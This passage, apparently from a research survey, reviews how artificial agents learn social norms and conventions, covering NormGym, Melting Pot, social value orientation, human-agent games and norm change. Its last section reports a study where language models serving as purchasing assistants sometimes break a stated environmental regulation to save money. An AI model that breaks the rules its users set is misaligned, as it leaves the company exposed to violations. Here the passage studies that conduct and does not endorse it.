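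This was an easy test in some respects. The villagers followed fixed scripts, each condition had only three trials, and critics sometimes named the chieftain the newcomer should have obeyed, which reveals the answer. Sarkar and colleagues also told the newcomer that harvesting the same fruit was good for the village, but this did not affect any payoffs. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can find the source of a group's norms, but not whether it would follow that source against its own interest.

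### Newer models and unfamiliar norms

Language models know many human norms from their training text, so a model that behaves well may be remembering a norm instead of inferring it. Recent tests therefore use arbitrary norms that a model can't have read about. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into simulated places such as a café, a post office or a clothing shop, among scripted agents that share one hidden norm. The 50 norms restrict where agents may go, how they move, how they queue, or who may take which seat. The simulation lets agents break any of them, but then marks the offender with a red cross that everyone can see.

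The newcomer has 200 steps to explore, and at each step it writes down in words what it thinks the norm is. It then performs new tasks using its last written belief, which it can no longer revise. A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task without any violations.

| Newcomer | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
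| Reinforcement learner, a million steps per norm | 8.0% to 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human participant for each norm | 88.0% |

The tasks themselves were easy for the best model, which completed 95.7% of them when norm violations did not count. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, because its success rate doubled when the researchers told it the norm. For queueing rules, the rate rose from 21% to 92%. The human figure includes only the best result for each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well an average person would do.

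Li and colleagues also looked at what changed the models' beliefs. The accuracy of these beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else penalised, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, but revised its belief only after being penalised itself. Most human participants said they learned either by watching others or equally from watching and making mistakes.

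This weakness matters outside the simulation because an agent that learns by breaking norms harms everybody else. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner has nearly the opposite weakness, since it draws conclusions from every apple an agent leaves alone. The stronger language models improved mostly in the first 50 steps and then stopped improving, though they kept breaking norms. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success rate on new norms from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still made almost no use of what others did.

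In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) test more strictly whether models can tell a norm from a habit. A small model joins two others to discuss exam questions. The two share a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they answer only "No response", and the newcomer loses the benefit of their reasoning. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions, even frontier models, mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding a module that studies earlier discussions and rewrites the newcomer's messages helped a good deal, though the results varied with the kind of norm.

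They next gave each established member personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and the modules that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. One module described the norm as requiring four separate markers when only one mattered. Modules that paid attention to refusals copied somewhat less.

Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. In earlier research, preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage. But the models kept copying the quirks, ran short of words, and did worse on both the norm and the exam questions. Both scores fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model for running the modules.

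Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a better result. They gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody enforced and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had solved perfectly. It still solved six perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. Several differences between the tests could explain the better result. Li and colleagues used a stronger model and norms it was already good at, and each red cross applied to a particular move. In the discussions, a refusal applied to a whole message, and the newcomer never saw an established member sanctioned because none of them broke the norm. To find out which marker mattered, the newcomer would have had to leave out one marker at a time and see when the others stopped answering.

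### Inferred norms compared with written ones

The table compares the three kinds of inference with a written rule. The figures for experience come from different games, so they are only a rough guide.

| Design | Evidence | Experience in the experiments | Form of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | none, the designer supplies it | none | text or code |
| Beliefs about candidate rules | others' behaviour | 300 steps, with 68 candidates supplied | list of rules with probabilities |
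| Sanction classifier | public record of sanctions | about 100 million steps, starting from random behaviour | weights of a neural network |
| Language-model newcomer | behaviour and sanctions | 200 steps, after training on vast amounts of text | sentence written by the model |

A written rule needs the least data, and the result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that current models follow an unfamiliar norm quite reliably once somebody states it. If a group can state its norms, telling the agent is better than making it infer them. Inference is useful for norms that members follow but cannot list, and for groups whose norms the designer cannot find out in advance.

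The forms also differ in how easily a person can check them. Someone could read the thirteen or so rules of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner and remove the mistaken ones. This would be worth doing, because an agent that believes it must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty will be reluctant to clean it just when cleaning is most urgent. A classifier has no list of rules, so an inspector could only show it scenes and note which ones it labels as disapproved. A language model's sentence is easy to read, but the description with four markers was wrong, and a reader who did not already know the norm could not have spotted the error.

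A written rule usually covers too little. Tennant and colleagues' agents, for example, followed their rule about partners but then chose the worst partners. Agents that infer norms, by contrast, tend to infer too many, because ambiguous behaviour supports several rules. The extra rules do little harm while obeying them takes little effort, but Wynn and colleagues' word limit shows how quickly that can change.

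Sanctions are ambiguous too. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent that fires at a rival to get a berry is recorded as disapproving of the rival. The classifiers were highly accurate early in training, which suggested to the researchers that the first patterns learned were simple, perhaps that agents zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Fights over food could therefore become a norm that the group enforces.

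All these designs also assume that the group has one set of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumes that everyone else already knows the rules and follows the same ones. It therefore doesn't have to estimate each agent's beliefs, but it can't represent a group that disagrees. Suppose that only half of the agents in the apple example respect the property rule, and the learner sees agents walk past the apple as often as they take it. If the learner assumes a violation cost of 1, one observation of each kind multiplies the odds of the rule by $1.86 \times 0.68$, or about 1.27. After about 25 such pairs, it is more than 95% sure that everybody follows the rule. If it assumes a cost of 3, each pair multiplies the odds by about 0.53, and the same evidence makes it sure that there is no rule. Both conclusions are wrong, because only half of the agents follow the rule.

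The sanction classifier learns from everyone's sanctions, so even an agent that prefers green berries earns a bonus for firing at green planters if the combined record indicates that planting green is punished. This helps a divided group agree on one crop, but it also gives the agents that punish most the largest influence on the norm. Agents that learn only from the sanctions around them could pick up the norm of their own neighbourhood, which may partly explain why the private version did worse in a game where everybody had to do the same work.

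When two groups in a community follow different norms, the difference is easier to learn if the groups look different. Some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rules apply only to agents that look like cleaners, and some norms in NormGym depend on the colour of an agent's shirt, so a learner can hold different expectations for different groups. If the groups look alike, the learner would have to infer each member's group from its behaviour, and none of these agents keeps a separate record of each member for deciding which norms apply to it.

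## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Most of the simulations described so far tested agents with the partners they had trained with. A high return in such a test shows that the group learned to work together, but not that any member could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Agents that train together for millions of steps adapt to each other's habits, and some of those habits are useless outside the group.

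In every successful group of five in Escape Room, for example, two agents always went to the door and three always pulled the lever. Suppose an experimenter forms a new group by taking one agent at random from each of five such groups, and the agents keep their old roles. Each has a 60% chance of being a lever-puller, so the new group has exactly three lever-pullers only about 35% of the time. About 32% of the time it has fewer, and the door stays shut even though the agents have the same social motives that worked before.

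Researchers also usually freeze agents before testing them, so the agents no longer learn from any reward. A test with unfamiliar partners therefore measures the habits that an intrinsic reward produced during training, and those habits depend partly on the agents' training partners.

### How Melting Pot scores agents

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* presents a suite of test scenarios. Each scenario combines a game, called the substrate, with some agents from a background population that the suite's designers trained in advance. Clean Up is one such substrate. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. The focal agents also cannot learn during the test, so it measures zero-shot generalization. The first version had more than 80 scenarios.

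The main score is the average return of the focal players:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of focal players and $R_i$ is what player $i$ earns from the environment, not counting intrinsic rewards. The sum leaves out the background players.

Scenarios differ in how many strangers they include. In resident mode the focal players are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode they are the minority, and often have to notice and follow the conventions of the group they join. The designers compare this uncertainty about numbers to that of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be rare or common. In universalization mode every player is a copy of the same agent. In Clean Up, an agent that always cleans would fail this test because nobody would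 pick apples, and one that never cleans would fail because no apples would grow.

The protocol draws each focal player independently, so the agents cannot rely on a fixed division of labour and have to decide who cleans by responding to each other during the episode. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the protocol and explains that the name "Melting Pot" compares the mixing of two populations to immigration from different cultures to one place.

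Agents may see each other's rewards in training but not in a test. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents saw each other's rewards, so they could do worse in such a test if their behaviour came to depend on that information. An agent that needed others' payoffs only to compute its own reward would not be affected by the missing information.

The main score also favours agents that exploit the background players, because those players' losses do not count. The designers suggest also measuring the background players' returns, and how evenly those returns are spread, to find out whether the focal agents do well at others' expense.

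Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained only on their own reward. Maximising the total is the same as having an impartial social value orientation, about 76° in a group of five. One likely reason for the result is that these agents train only with partners that also maximise the group's reward, so they never learn to deal with any others. The finding isn't specific to social dilemmas, however, since the suite also includes competitive games and games in which all players want the same thing.

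### Training with more varied partners

If agents do badly with strangers because their training partners were too alike, more varied partners should help. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues used social value orientation (SVO) to create that variety. For each two-player game, they trained four agents with linear SVO at angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. At −15°, an agent gains slightly when its partner loses. They then froze these four agents, trained a new agent against them, and tested it on Melting Pot 2.0 scenarios with partners it had never met.

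The new agent had no social motive, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn from partners with different orientations. It does not show how a prosocial agent performs with unfamiliar partners.

Three of the games are grid versions of two-player dilemmas. The table gives the agent's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
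| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Players collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, each earns the expected payoff for the mix of colours the two are carrying. If both hold three green and one red in the Stag Hunt, each counts as cooperating with 75% probability and earns 2.75. The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and four kinds of mushroom. Red ones reward only the player who eats them, green ones reward everybody and blue ones reward only the others. Orange ones slightly reduce the eater's reward and destroy red mushrooms.

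Training partners without social motives all learned much the same behavior, while those with SVO ranged from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, in line with their SVO angles.

The next table gives the test scores. In each scenario the best agent in the comparison scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and the final score is the average over all scenarios. Agents that moved at random scored 0 in every game, and agents trained directly on the test partners scored between 0.90 and 1. "Early versions" refers to fictitious co-play, a method in which the training partners include copies of themselves from the start and middle of their own training, when they played less well.

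| Training partners | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied SVO | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Selfish | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Varied SVO, with early versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish, with early versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| None (an ordinary selfish agent) | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, where the gain over selfish partners was 0.02. Madhushani and colleagues averaged the scores over three training runs and gave no margin of error, so a difference this small could be due to chance. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, varied partners made the new agent worse. In the mushroom game, varying the partners' skill helped much more than varying their orientation.

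The Stag Hunt result has a plausible explanation. Selfish agents in this game learn to defect, and the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect too. An agent trained only with such partners defects on everyone, so it earns 2 with a stranger who would have cooperated, when cooperating would have earned it 4. The agent trained with varied partners met both cooperators and defectors, and tended to match what its partner did.

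This conditional behaviour also appeared in Chicken, but in reverse, because the best response there is to give way to a defector and defect against a cooperator. This behaviour did not raise the score. Most test partners leaned towards defection, and agents trained with selfish partners did better against partners that cooperated about 40% of the time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the new agents learned to defect. Several of the test partners reward cooperation, such as one that copies the agent's last move. Over ten meetings with this partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 30, while one that always defects earns 14 (5 in the first meeting and 1 in each of the other nine). The new agents never learned this because none of their training partners reciprocated.

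Linear SVO makes reciprocity unlikely with these payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, which is worthwhile at angles above about 34°. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, which is worthwhile above about 14°. If agents consider only the next meeting, those at 60° and 75° therefore cooperate with everyone, and those at −15° and 0° cooperate with no one. An agent between 14° and 34° would cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, the opposite of reciprocity, so choosing other angles would not have produced a reciprocating partner.

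### Strangers who take advantage

As the earlier payoff tables showed, an agent with a large SVO angle or a large fixed penalty for defecting keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. Tests among agents trained together don't reveal this weakness because none of the agents exploit it.

An inequity-averse agent is safer from defectors, but it cooperates only if it is fairly sure that its partner will. After thousands of episodes with the same partners, it may have enough evidence to be that sure, but it has little about a stranger.

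Many agents will encounter unfamiliar human partners. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people in the United States play a two-player game called Coins with trained agents. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear in a small room. Picking up a coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points.

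A selfish agent takes every coin it can reach. If half of those coins are the other player's, each coin adds 1 point to the pair's total and removes 1 point on average, so the expected total is zero. The selfish agents' collective return did stay around zero throughout training. With linear SVO, taking the other player's coin is worthwhile only if the angle is below 26.6°, where its tangent is 1/2. Agents at 45° learned to leave those coins alone, and the collective return rose markedly.

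The researchers used agents with angles of 0° (selfish) and 45°, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. In the first experiment, 101 participants played with all four agents, earned 10 cents a point and rated their partners. They gave the 45° agents an average of 2.5 for warmth on a five-point scale and the selfish agents 0.75. They preferred either 45° agent to either selfish one, and preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient selfish one, which could do them more damage. Preferences followed the same pattern in a second experiment, where payoffs were raised so that nobody could lose points.

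In the third experiment, 301 participants each played one round with an agent, then chose whether to play a second round with it or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent. Warmth predicted the choice better than the participant's own score did. An agent that treats people well may therefore gain partners that a selfish agent would lose, which would partly make up for being easy to exploit.

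Some participants exploited the 45° agents. One wrote that they had stolen an agent's coins because it "wasn't very smart", and that they felt "kind of bad" about it. Another described an agent as too cautious and easy to pick on, but denied picking on it. McKee and colleagues point out that such guilt conflicts with other research in which people were keen to exploit benevolent AI. The selfish agents provoked anger. These remarks are anecdotes, and participants who felt no guilt had less reason to mention the coins they took.

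The experiments also cannot show that people prefer agents with a social value orientation to agents that follow a norm. Participants judged the agents by their behaviour, and an agent with a rule against taking the other player's coins would have behaved in nearly the same way.

### Joining a group that already has a convention

An agent joining a new group can fail even when nobody wants to exploit it. If everyone drives on the left, a considerate driver who keeps to the right is still a danger, and the driver cannot infer which convention the group uses from payoffs that are equal under both. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) proposes a way for an agent to learn the group's convention before joining it.

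They start from the observation that self-play, in which agents learn by playing with one another in simulation, finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one the group uses. Imitating a small sample of the group's behaviour is not enough either, because the sample leaves most situations uncovered. But if the group is in some equilibrium, a few observations may be enough to show which one, and agents can then learn the rest through self-play.

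During self-play, each simulated agent therefore maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of observed situations $s$ and actions $a$ for the group member whose place agent $i$ takes, and $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would choose the same action. The second term rises as the agent's behaviour comes closer to the group's, and $\lambda$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets its weight. Like a norm-compliance reward, this term depends on conduct and not on payoffs. It involves no approval or sanctions, though, so it teaches a convention rather than a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

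Lerer and Peysakhovich analyze a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to their best reply. They prove that players who start from the observed actions reach the group's convention from at least as many starting points as players who don't, and from more if the sample includes the right situation. The proof applies to games in which a player gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it.

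They use the observations only as a starting point because forcing agents to obey them can create false equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that made the same choice. The equilibria are all A and all B. If a designer forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching. For the same reason, $\lambda$ should in principle shrink to zero during training, but keeping it fixed caused no visible problems in their experiments.

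In the first of three test games, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Both kinds of group did well, but an agent moved into a group with the other convention earned much less. With 20 observations, two for each agent, the new method led agents to drive on the side the group used. Imitation alone failed with the same data.

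In the second game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move there. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, ways to assign different symbols to the landmarks, so pairs trained separately could not understand each other. A new speaker could learn the language by imitation, since it only has to match three goals with three symbols. A new listener also has to know how to reach the landmark from wherever it is. Imitation failed badly for listeners with fewer than about 1,000 observations, while the combined method succeeded with far fewer.

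The third game was a grid version of the Stag Hunt in which plants are worth 1 and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if they reach it together. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. To produce partners that hunt, the researchers had to change the payoffs during training, giving nothing for plants and a small reward for reaching the stag alone. A newcomer trained with a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt too, and earned nearly as much as two hunters trained together. In earlier work, the two researchers had made joint hunting more likely by making agents prosocial, whereas here observations of hunters were often enough for an agent with selfish payoffs to learn to hunt.

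In all three games, nobody gains by abandoning the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave to future work games like Clean Up, where agents must agree on a convention and also resist the temptation to free-ride. Their method also assumes that the group is already in a stable equilibrium.

### Crossing the road with people

Meeting a stranger at a junction raises both problems, since each party wants to go first and both lose if neither gives way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Both can change only their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses points while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the vehicle's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

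They first recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the games that went well with those that went badly. They found three principles that distinguished them:

- *Outcome predictability.* In good games it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers trained a network to predict the outcome at each moment and measured how uncertain its predictions were.
- *Value alignment.* In good games one player presses on and the other yields. The researchers measured this by adding up the two players' SVO angles, and the sum in good games was close to 90°.
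- *Advantage awareness.* The player who starts closer or faster usually goes first, and the vehicle, which has less to lose in a collision, goes first more often when neither has a head start.

They then wrote the principles into the instructions for a language model. Current models are too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained a small, fast network to imitate the decisions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a lightweight model, under each set of instructions. Twenty-four new participants played 72 games each against these networks, believing their opponents were human.

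Pairs of a person and the norm-informed network earned nearly four times as many points in total as pairs in which the network's model had been told only the rules and the scoring, and 43% more than the human pairs in the first experiment. The reported figures imply that a person and the norm-informed network earned about 120 points a game together and human pairs about 84, out of a possible 150. People who played with the norm-informed network averaged 68 points each, more than with any other version, while the network earned about 52.

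The fourfold gain is less impressive because a simpler version, instructed only to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, came within about 11% of the norm-informed total. Most of the improvement over the weakest version can therefore come from avoiding crashes, with the three principles adding a smaller gain in efficiency. The model given the principles also had more information than its rivals, since its instructions included running values for uncertainty and for both players' SVO.

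Yang and colleagues call the three principles social norms, but they inferred them from players' behavior, not from what players approved of. One of the three is a measure of social value orientation. The results therefore support combining norms with concern for others, but do not show that norms work better than concern for others.

This use of SVO also differs from giving an agent a fixed angle, because the angle here describes how a player is currently moving. It is small for a player racing ahead and large for one holding back. If two players are both at 75°, their angles add up to 150° and both wait. If both are at 20°, the sum is 40° and they may collide. To bring the sum to 90°, an agent has to yield to a partner who presses on and go ahead of one who hesitates, which a fixed concern for others does not enable it to do.

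Players that respond to their partners can still fail to coordinate if both respond in the same way. When each network played against a copy of itself, versions without advantage awareness scored consistently lower because nothing settled which copy should go first. The head start gives both copies a shared signal, like the coin toss that lets two agents with different favourites agree.

Imitation did poorly here too. Networks trained to copy the human games never matched the norm-informed network, and the one that copied only the best games did worse than those that also copied poorer ones. Its training data contained no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Fictitious co-play in the mushroom game gave a similar result, since training with partners of mixed skill prepared an agent better for strangers than training with skilled partners alone.

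Yang and colleagues also built the principles into the reward of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent received a bonus for raising both players' expected scores and penalties for uncertainty and for an SVO sum far from 90°. Its predicted collision risk fell to about 0.05, while that of an agent rewarded only for the task stayed near 0.15. In a tournament of ten programs, it had the highest individual and pair scores. However, its reward also gave twice as much weight to collision risk, which could explain part of the difference. Most of its tournament opponents were the kinds of imitation network it had trained against, so they were largely familiar to it.

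## Tests in which the group's expectations change

The tests with unfamiliar partners placed an agent among people or agents it had never met. An agent can have similar trouble in its own group if the group's expectations change.

A group can change how it behaves, what it approves of, or what its members earn from each action. Suppose five agents share an orchard and never pick from the trees beside the river, only because those trees are further away. If they start picking there, their behaviour has changed. If they still stay away but begin to disapprove of any agent that picks there, only their approval has changed. If the riverside trees begin to bear twice as many apples, the payoffs have changed. The table shows which of these changes affect each intrinsic reward.

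| Intrinsic reward | Others behave differently | Others approve of different things | Payoffs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion or SVO | only through payoffs | no | yes |
| Written rule | no | no | no |
| Belief-weighted penalty | yes | only if others' behaviour shows it | no |
| Sanctioning reward, classifier still learning | only through sanctions | yes, through sanctions | no |
| Sanctioning reward, classifier frozen | no | no | no |

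Every agent also receives the environment's own reward, so new payoffs reach all of them by that route.

An inequity-averse agent reacts to a sanction that takes points away because the sanction changes payoffs, but its reaction depends on who is ahead. Suppose all five agents have 50 points and one of them is fined 50. With $\alpha = 1$, that agent's utility falls by 100, because it loses 50 points and is now 50 behind everyone else. If it had been 50 points ahead of everyone, with $\beta = 0.6$, its utility would have fallen by only 20, because the fine would also have removed a guilt penalty of 30. Neither figure depends on what the agent did to be fined.

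Inequity aversion also judges incomes against equal shares, even when the group adopts a different standard. Suppose five agents have earned 10 each, and the group decides that whoever cleans the river should earn 14 and the rest 9. With $\alpha = 1$, each of the other four loses 1 point of income and another 1.25 to envy. They therefore have a reason to resist the new arrangement even if everyone approves of it. The human experiments showed that people can learn a new attitude to inequality from someone else, but these agents keep the weights their designer chose.

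### A classifier that had to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a database of sanctions could help agents adapt to local customs, such as the driving patterns of different cities. Their agents learn from sanctions what the group disapproves of, so they should be well placed to notice when that changes. But in the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier that predicts sanctions after 50 million steps, about a ninth of the training time in Allelopathic Harvest. Each agent's model of the norm then stayed fixed while the rest of its behaviour kept changing. The classifiers continued to predict sanctions fairly well, so the groups' sanctioning seems to have changed little.

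The researchers also let the classifier keep learning in ten runs of Clean Up with two kinds of waste. The collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest two possible causes.

Punishment can lag behind behaviour. Most agents stop free-riding within the first 100 million steps. If they don't reduce their firing equally fast, most of the agents they hit by chance will be cooperators. A classifier trained on these hits learns to predict disapproval of cooperators, and agents then earn a bonus for firing at cooperators.

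The other problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it had learned as it trains on new data. Once idle agents have disappeared, the training data contain no new examples of idleness being sanctioned. The classifier may then stop labelling idleness as disapproved, and idle agents can return without being punished.

The training method may add to the first problem, because it gives equal weight to shots and to decisions not to shoot. In the earlier invented example, working agents made up 600 of 1,000 possible targets, and the classifier's estimate for them was about 40%. Suppose they now make up 950, and the group fires at 25 of them and at 3 of the 50 idle agents, which are almost the same rates as before. Working agents are then 89% of those hit and 95% of those spared, so the estimate becomes

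$$\frac{0.89}{0.89 + 0.95} \approx 48\%.$$

If every agent works, both shares are 100% and the estimate is 50%, which counts as disapproval no matter how rarely anyone fires. A classifier that keeps learning could therefore start to label cooperation as disapproved once every agent cooperates. Vinitsky and colleagues do not list this among their possible causes, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the three.

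The result weakens the claim that agents which learn norms from sanctions will adapt. With learning switched off, such an agent resembles one with a written rule, except that the rule came from the group's first 50 million steps. If the group later had good reason to change from red berries to green, its members would still earn a bonus for firing at green planters, and only the environment's reward would favor the change. That reward may have slowly worked against the norm in groups that had settled on blue, which no agent preferred, since their share of blue berries drifted slightly toward the end of training.

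When the agents kept learning, they could not sustain even a norm that nobody had tried to change. A designer might keep the classifier from forgetting by mixing old sanctions into later training, but these would slow its response to a real change in the norm.

### New members and new groups

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether their rule learners could pass on norms as the group's members changed. Six agents shared the orchard, two in each role, and three of them began with full knowledge of the rules. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps. When it died, a new agent took over its role, initially assigning each candidate rule only a 5% probability.

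The ban on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to obey it, so a newcomer could learn it from five others. Obligations were much less likely to survive, because most applied to a single role. A new cleaner, for example, could learn its duty only from the one other cleaner. Even when agents lived for 600 steps, groups did not reliably preserve their obligations and eventually forgot them all.

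Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think that the agents' random draws of rules contributed, because an agent abandoned a task partway through if its next draw didn't include the obligation. If a task lasts three draws, an agent that is 90% sure of the rule has a 73% chance of drawing it every time, while one that is 60% sure has a 22% chance. Each abandoned task also gives the other agents less reason to believe in the rule, so they abandon more tasks too.

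The group's norms changed in this experiment, and the agents' beliefs changed with them. But nobody had chosen the change, and an agent that follows its group will also drop a useful rule when the group does. The lost rules included the cleaning obligations, which had contributed most to the collective return.

The three learners with no experienced agents to copy did not all believe in the same rules at first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked how they came to agree by comparing two averages of their beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a rule and the third is 5% sure, the ordinary average is 65%, but the geometric mean is only 36%, because a single low value lowers it more. In the simulations, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean later rose steeply, which indicates that the last doubtful agents had accepted the rules. These curves cover only the five strongest rules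 that ended with a belief of at least 95%, so they do not show how often agreement failed.

Neither experiment replaces one rule with another partway through. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave that to future work and suggest agents that follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and negotiate new rules when it is worth the effort.

Their updating formula gives some idea of how one norm would replace another. In the example of the neighbour's apple, a learner that has seen 10 agents walk past must see 9 thefts in a row before its belief in the property rule drops below 50%. After 50 agents it takes 74 thefts, and after 100 it takes 156. The learner takes longer to give up an older norm because the formula assumes that rules never change.

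A designer could correct this by having the learner assume a small chance, say 1% after each observation, that the rule has come into force or lapsed. The learner's belief then levels off at about 98%, and nine thefts are enough to bring it below 50% however old the rule is. However, two thefts by neighbours bring it below 95%, the level at which some of these agents obey a rule, so the learner would sometimes stop obeying a rule that was still in force. A learner that assumed fixed rules and had seen 50 agents walk past would keep obeying through 66 thefts.

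Alcaraz is concerned that agents that learn norms from demonstrations may struggle in new environments that have norms the demonstrations did not include.

### Rewriting a written norm

A written rule is quick to edit, but an agent trained on the old version may need to train again. Normative restraining bolts, for example, are a family of methods that subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it breaks a rule. The agent learns a single estimate of each action's value that combines the task with all the rules, so nobody can remove one rule after training.

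In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, addressed this with multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns separate estimates for separate goals. For each norm $i$, the agent estimates how many violations will follow from an action, $N_i(s,a)$, with later ones counting for less. It then picks the action with the highest value of

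$$Q(s,a) - \sum_i f_i(t)\, w_i\, N_i(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated reward from the task and $w_i$ is the penalty for breaking norm $i$. The switch $f_i(t)$ is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting it to 0, without new training. The penalties may need recalculating, but the most expensive part of that calculation does not have to be repeated.

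One test of a norm change used a single agent, a merchant that gathers wood and ore on a grid. A rule forbade it to cut wood, with a penalty of 88.1 for doing so. After 15 steps, a new permission allowed it to cut wood if it had none, and a bonus of 88.1 cancelled the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second once the permission applied, and then went back to obeying the ban.

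The norm does change partway through an episode, but this is an easy test because the agent had trained with both the ban and the permission, and the switch signalled exactly when to change. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the feature as deactivating and reactivating specific norms. A norm that nobody anticipated would still need its own training. The estimates also assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training, so they may be wrong once a norm no longer applies. Finding the penalties for just two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

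Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, moved to the much larger world of Pac-Man and gave up the separate estimates, because standard software for deep reinforcement learning did not support them. For every set of rules, they trained a new agent and searched for new penalties, testing 100 combinations with five agents each. One set banned eating ghosts, and a second added an exception for the blue ghost. This small change raised the training needed from 2.5 million steps to between 5 and 10 million. The hardest sets needed 20 million steps, which takes about five hours per agent on one processor core, so a full search for one of them takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

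### Language models and new information about a rule

A language model can act on a new rule in its prompt without being trained on it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (August 2026) examined how much other information in the prompt changes a model's response to a rule. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to watch costs. A state environmental regulation required suppliers to be certified for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. A model complied if it recommended a certified supplier.

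The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine for breaking it. One version stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, while an informational version mentioned only that the state had enacted a regulation. The small fine was $2,400, the same amount saved by buying from the cheapest uncertified supplier. Because an audit was described as unlikely, the expected fine was less than the saving. The table gives the percentage of compliant answers for five of the models.

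| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine | Informational, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
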